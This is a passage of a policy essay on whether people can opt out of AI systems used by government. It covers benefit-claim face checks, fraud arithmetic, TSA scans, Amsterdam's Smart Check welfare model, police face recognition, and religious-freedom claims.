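If 1% of claimants opt out, the clerks see 1,000 people at a total cost of $420,000, or $420 per person. If 10% opt out, they see 10,000 people for $600,000, or $60 per person. The number of objectors is ten times higher, but the total cost rises by only 43%. Spread over all 100,000 claims, the clerks cost $4.20 per claim at the 1% rate and $6 at the 10% rate.

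The office's lawyer could argue that one woman's conscientious objection costs the public $420. Her lawyer could argue that it costs $20, because the office must keep a counter anyway for people whose faces or disabilities the software can't handle. Her lawyer has the better argument if the counter already exists. If the office would have to create one only for religious objectors, it is fair to count most of the $400,000.

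The fixed cost also means a small office would find an opt-out harder to afford than a large one would. A rural county with 500 claims a year can't keep a separate team for five objectors, although it could train someone who already works at the front desk.

### When impostors opt out too

In the example so far, the people who opt out are as honest as everyone else. Now suppose that 200 of the 100,000 claims come from impostors. The software catches 90% of the impostors it checks, and a clerk checking passports catches 60%. If nobody could opt out, 20 impostors would get through.

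| Honest claimants who opt out | Impostors who opt out | People at the counter | Impostors at the counter | Impostors who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 2 | about 21 |
| 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 20 | 26 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,098 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 50% | 10,080 | 100 | 50 |

In this example, fraud depends little on how many honest people object and far more on how many impostors learn to ask for a clerk. If half of the impostors do, two and a half times as many get through as when nobody can opt out.

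The number of honest objectors does affect how easily the office can respond. When 1% of honest people opt out, about one person in 11 at the counter is an impostor, so the clerks have good reason to question everybody carefully. When 10% opt out, only about one in 101 is an impostor, and careful questioning would delay thousands of honest people. The last row assumes the clerks stay equally careful with nine times as many people to see, which may be optimistic.

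I chose these numbers to make the problem visible, and an agency's own may be quite different.

The result holds only if the clerks are worse than the software at spotting impostors. If the clerks also caught 90%, only 20 impostors would get through, however many people opted out. An impostor may also be reluctant to hand a forged passport to a person who can ask questions.

Real fraud can be much rarer. The Social Security Administration's 2025 check on phone claims found that only two of more than 110,000 had a high probability of fraud, according to GovExec's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). The agency held each claim for three days to run the check, which slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. Honest people waited because of the automated check, not because anyone had refused it. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after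 finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency then dropped the hold.

The software may have missed some fraud, and other transactions are riskier. A Social Security spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that in about four weeks the agency had flagged 20,000 Social Security numbers because a caller tried to change the bank account for a payment and failed a security check. The agency said its measures had avoided $19.9 million in losses. Failing the check doesn't prove fraud, but a thief has a clear reason to redirect a payment. An agency could reasonably let anyone make a new claim through a clerk but require stronger proof of identity before it changes a bank account.

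### What the objector risks

Objectors can bear some of the burden of opting out, even when the law lets them refuse. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, says its face scans are voluntary. The TSA's head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told Congress in January 2026 that officers check the identity documents of travelers who opt out, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report*.

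*Comply to Fly?*, a report on TSA facial recognition by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, draws on 420 responses from travelers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of those who opted out, 67% reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they saw as extra scrutiny, and 99% of travelers said nobody had told them aloud that they could refuse (University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*). People with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond, so the true rate of bad experiences may be much lower. Still, an objector who expects humiliation at the front of a line may accept the scan.

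She might also get a better or worse decision from a person than from the software. Amsterdam tested this with Smart Check, a model that used 15 facts about a welfare applicant to decide whether an investigator should review the application. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed the results.

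The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens. The city adjusted the training data to correct this, then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find a problem as before. The city shelved the project that November.

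An applicant who asked for a human during that pilot would probably have been less likely to face a needless investigation. She would still have faced bias, because Amsterdam's caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men. The comparison is imperfect because the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot and nobody directly compared them. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the city set the threshold for flagging people too low, a mistake the city could easily have corrected.

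Smart Check was a simple model by today's standards, and a newer system might clearly outperform caseworkers. A claimant who declined it would then accept a higher risk of a wrong decision for the sake of her conscience. An adult should be free to do that, as long as the office tells her about that risk and lets her appeal.

### Police cameras and predictions

Police now use AI on people who have not requested any public service. In November 2026, police in Norwich, England, used live face recognition to check more than 7,000 passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people and found no matches, according to *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. Police in Brighton stopped four people during a similar operation. The British government is also using the technology in two parts of London as part of a campaign against knife crime (Crow's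 Nest, *UK police deployed live facial recognition*, 2026).

Police in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh have opened a command center that uses both face recognition and drones, and Sydney's city council has proposed adding AI to its public cameras. In the United States, many towns have license plate cameras from the company Flock Safety, but some are giving them up. Lowell, Arkansas, passed an ordinance in November requiring their removal, and the board of Grand Blanc Township, Michigan, voted 5–2 to end its contract.

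Predictive tools are harder to notice. Some estimate where burglaries are likely, to help commanders direct patrols, and others estimate how likely a particular person is to commit a crime. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits. It still allows software to help officers assess someone already linked to a crime by objective facts. A person scored by such a tool is in much the same position as a claimant with a fraud score, since the police require nothing of her.

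### Why an opt-out fails in the street

A pupil who declines an AI tutor can ask the school for a different lesson. A pedestrian who objects to a police camera can only ask the police not to use it on her, because she isn't receiving a service that they could provide in another way.

If a police force agreed to exempt a woman whose religion forbids letting a machine read her face, its software would have to recognize her in order to ignore her. The police would have to store her photograph and compare it with every face in the street, including hers. She would undergo the scan she objected to, and the police would have a list of people with unusual religious beliefs. She could wear a badge instead, but it would reveal her religion to everyone, and a wanted man could wear one to avoid being scanned.

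The police could do more for her by announcing where the camera is and leaving another route open. That would be easy with a camera van parked on one street for an afternoon, but impossible if cameras covered the whole city center.

A suspect has an even weaker claim to an exemption. In the benefits example, only half of the impostors opted out, but nearly everyone on a police watchlist would want to. Police already arrest and fingerprint people without their consent, and a system that needed a fugitive's permission would be of little use in finding him.

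Other people may depend on a police camera search for their safety. If a man who has threatened to kill his former wife opts out, the camera may fail to find him and she may be harmed, whereas a girl who learns less arithmetic because her parents declined an AI tutor bears most of the loss herself. Nobody in *Yoder* had shown any harm to public safety, and a police lawyer could show such harm far more easily than a school district could.

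The police should still have to show that a system protects people. A woman who believes the scan is a sin can fairly ask what the police gained from 7,000 scans. The operation in Norwich doesn't prove face recognition is useless, since the watchlist may have been short or the people on it may have stayed away. The British government says the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

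At airports, whether travelers can decline a face scan depends on its purpose. According to AARP, an American organization for older people, everyone may decline the TSA's scan before a flight, but only US citizens may decline one at the US border. The European Union requires face scans and fingerprints from non-EU travelers when they first enter. Governments are more willing to offer a choice when a document check can do the same job than when they want to control who comes in.

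### Claims that could still succeed

Claims about religious dress are the easiest of these to accommodate. Face-matching software uses the face, not the hair, so police rarely have a good reason to make someone remove a headscarf or turban for a photograph. In 2024 New York City agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle a lawsuit over officers who had made people remove religious head coverings for arrest photographs. A veil that covers the face is harder to accommodate, but a female officer could check the woman's identity in private. The woman would be objecting to something the police required her to do, and they could accommodate her and still know who she was.

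Worshippers also have a strong claim if police watch them because of their religion. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), Muslims in New Jersey said that New York police had monitored mosques, businesses and student groups after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly with cameras aimed at mosques. A federal appeals court let their case go ahead. Their claim rested on unequal treatment, so it didn't matter that the police hadn't ordered them to do anything, as it usually would if they had sought an exemption.

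Face recognition would greatly reduce the work that kind of surveillance takes. A single camera could record who attended Friday prayers each week, which once required officers who knew the congregation. The claim is weaker if a mosque stands on a shopping street where police scan everyone. Even there, the police could turn the camera away from the entrance or switch it off during services.

Some limits protect people without requiring them to state a belief. Legislators can restrict who goes on a watchlist, require police to delete scans of faces that don't match, and punish officers who misuse the data. Misuse is a real concern. Crow's Nest reports that authorities have investigated, charged or arrested officers from four American police departments over misuse of license-plate data. None of these limits would let a wanted man exempt himself.

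Britain is considering such rules. In November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition and similar technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). These would be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but says lawmakers still have to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

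Such rules wouldn't satisfy a woman who believes that any scan of her face is a sin, even if the police delete it a second later. She would need the police to remove the camera, and her neighbors would then lose whatever protection it gave them. Whether to remove it is a decision for the whole town, like the one Lowell made about its license-plate readers.
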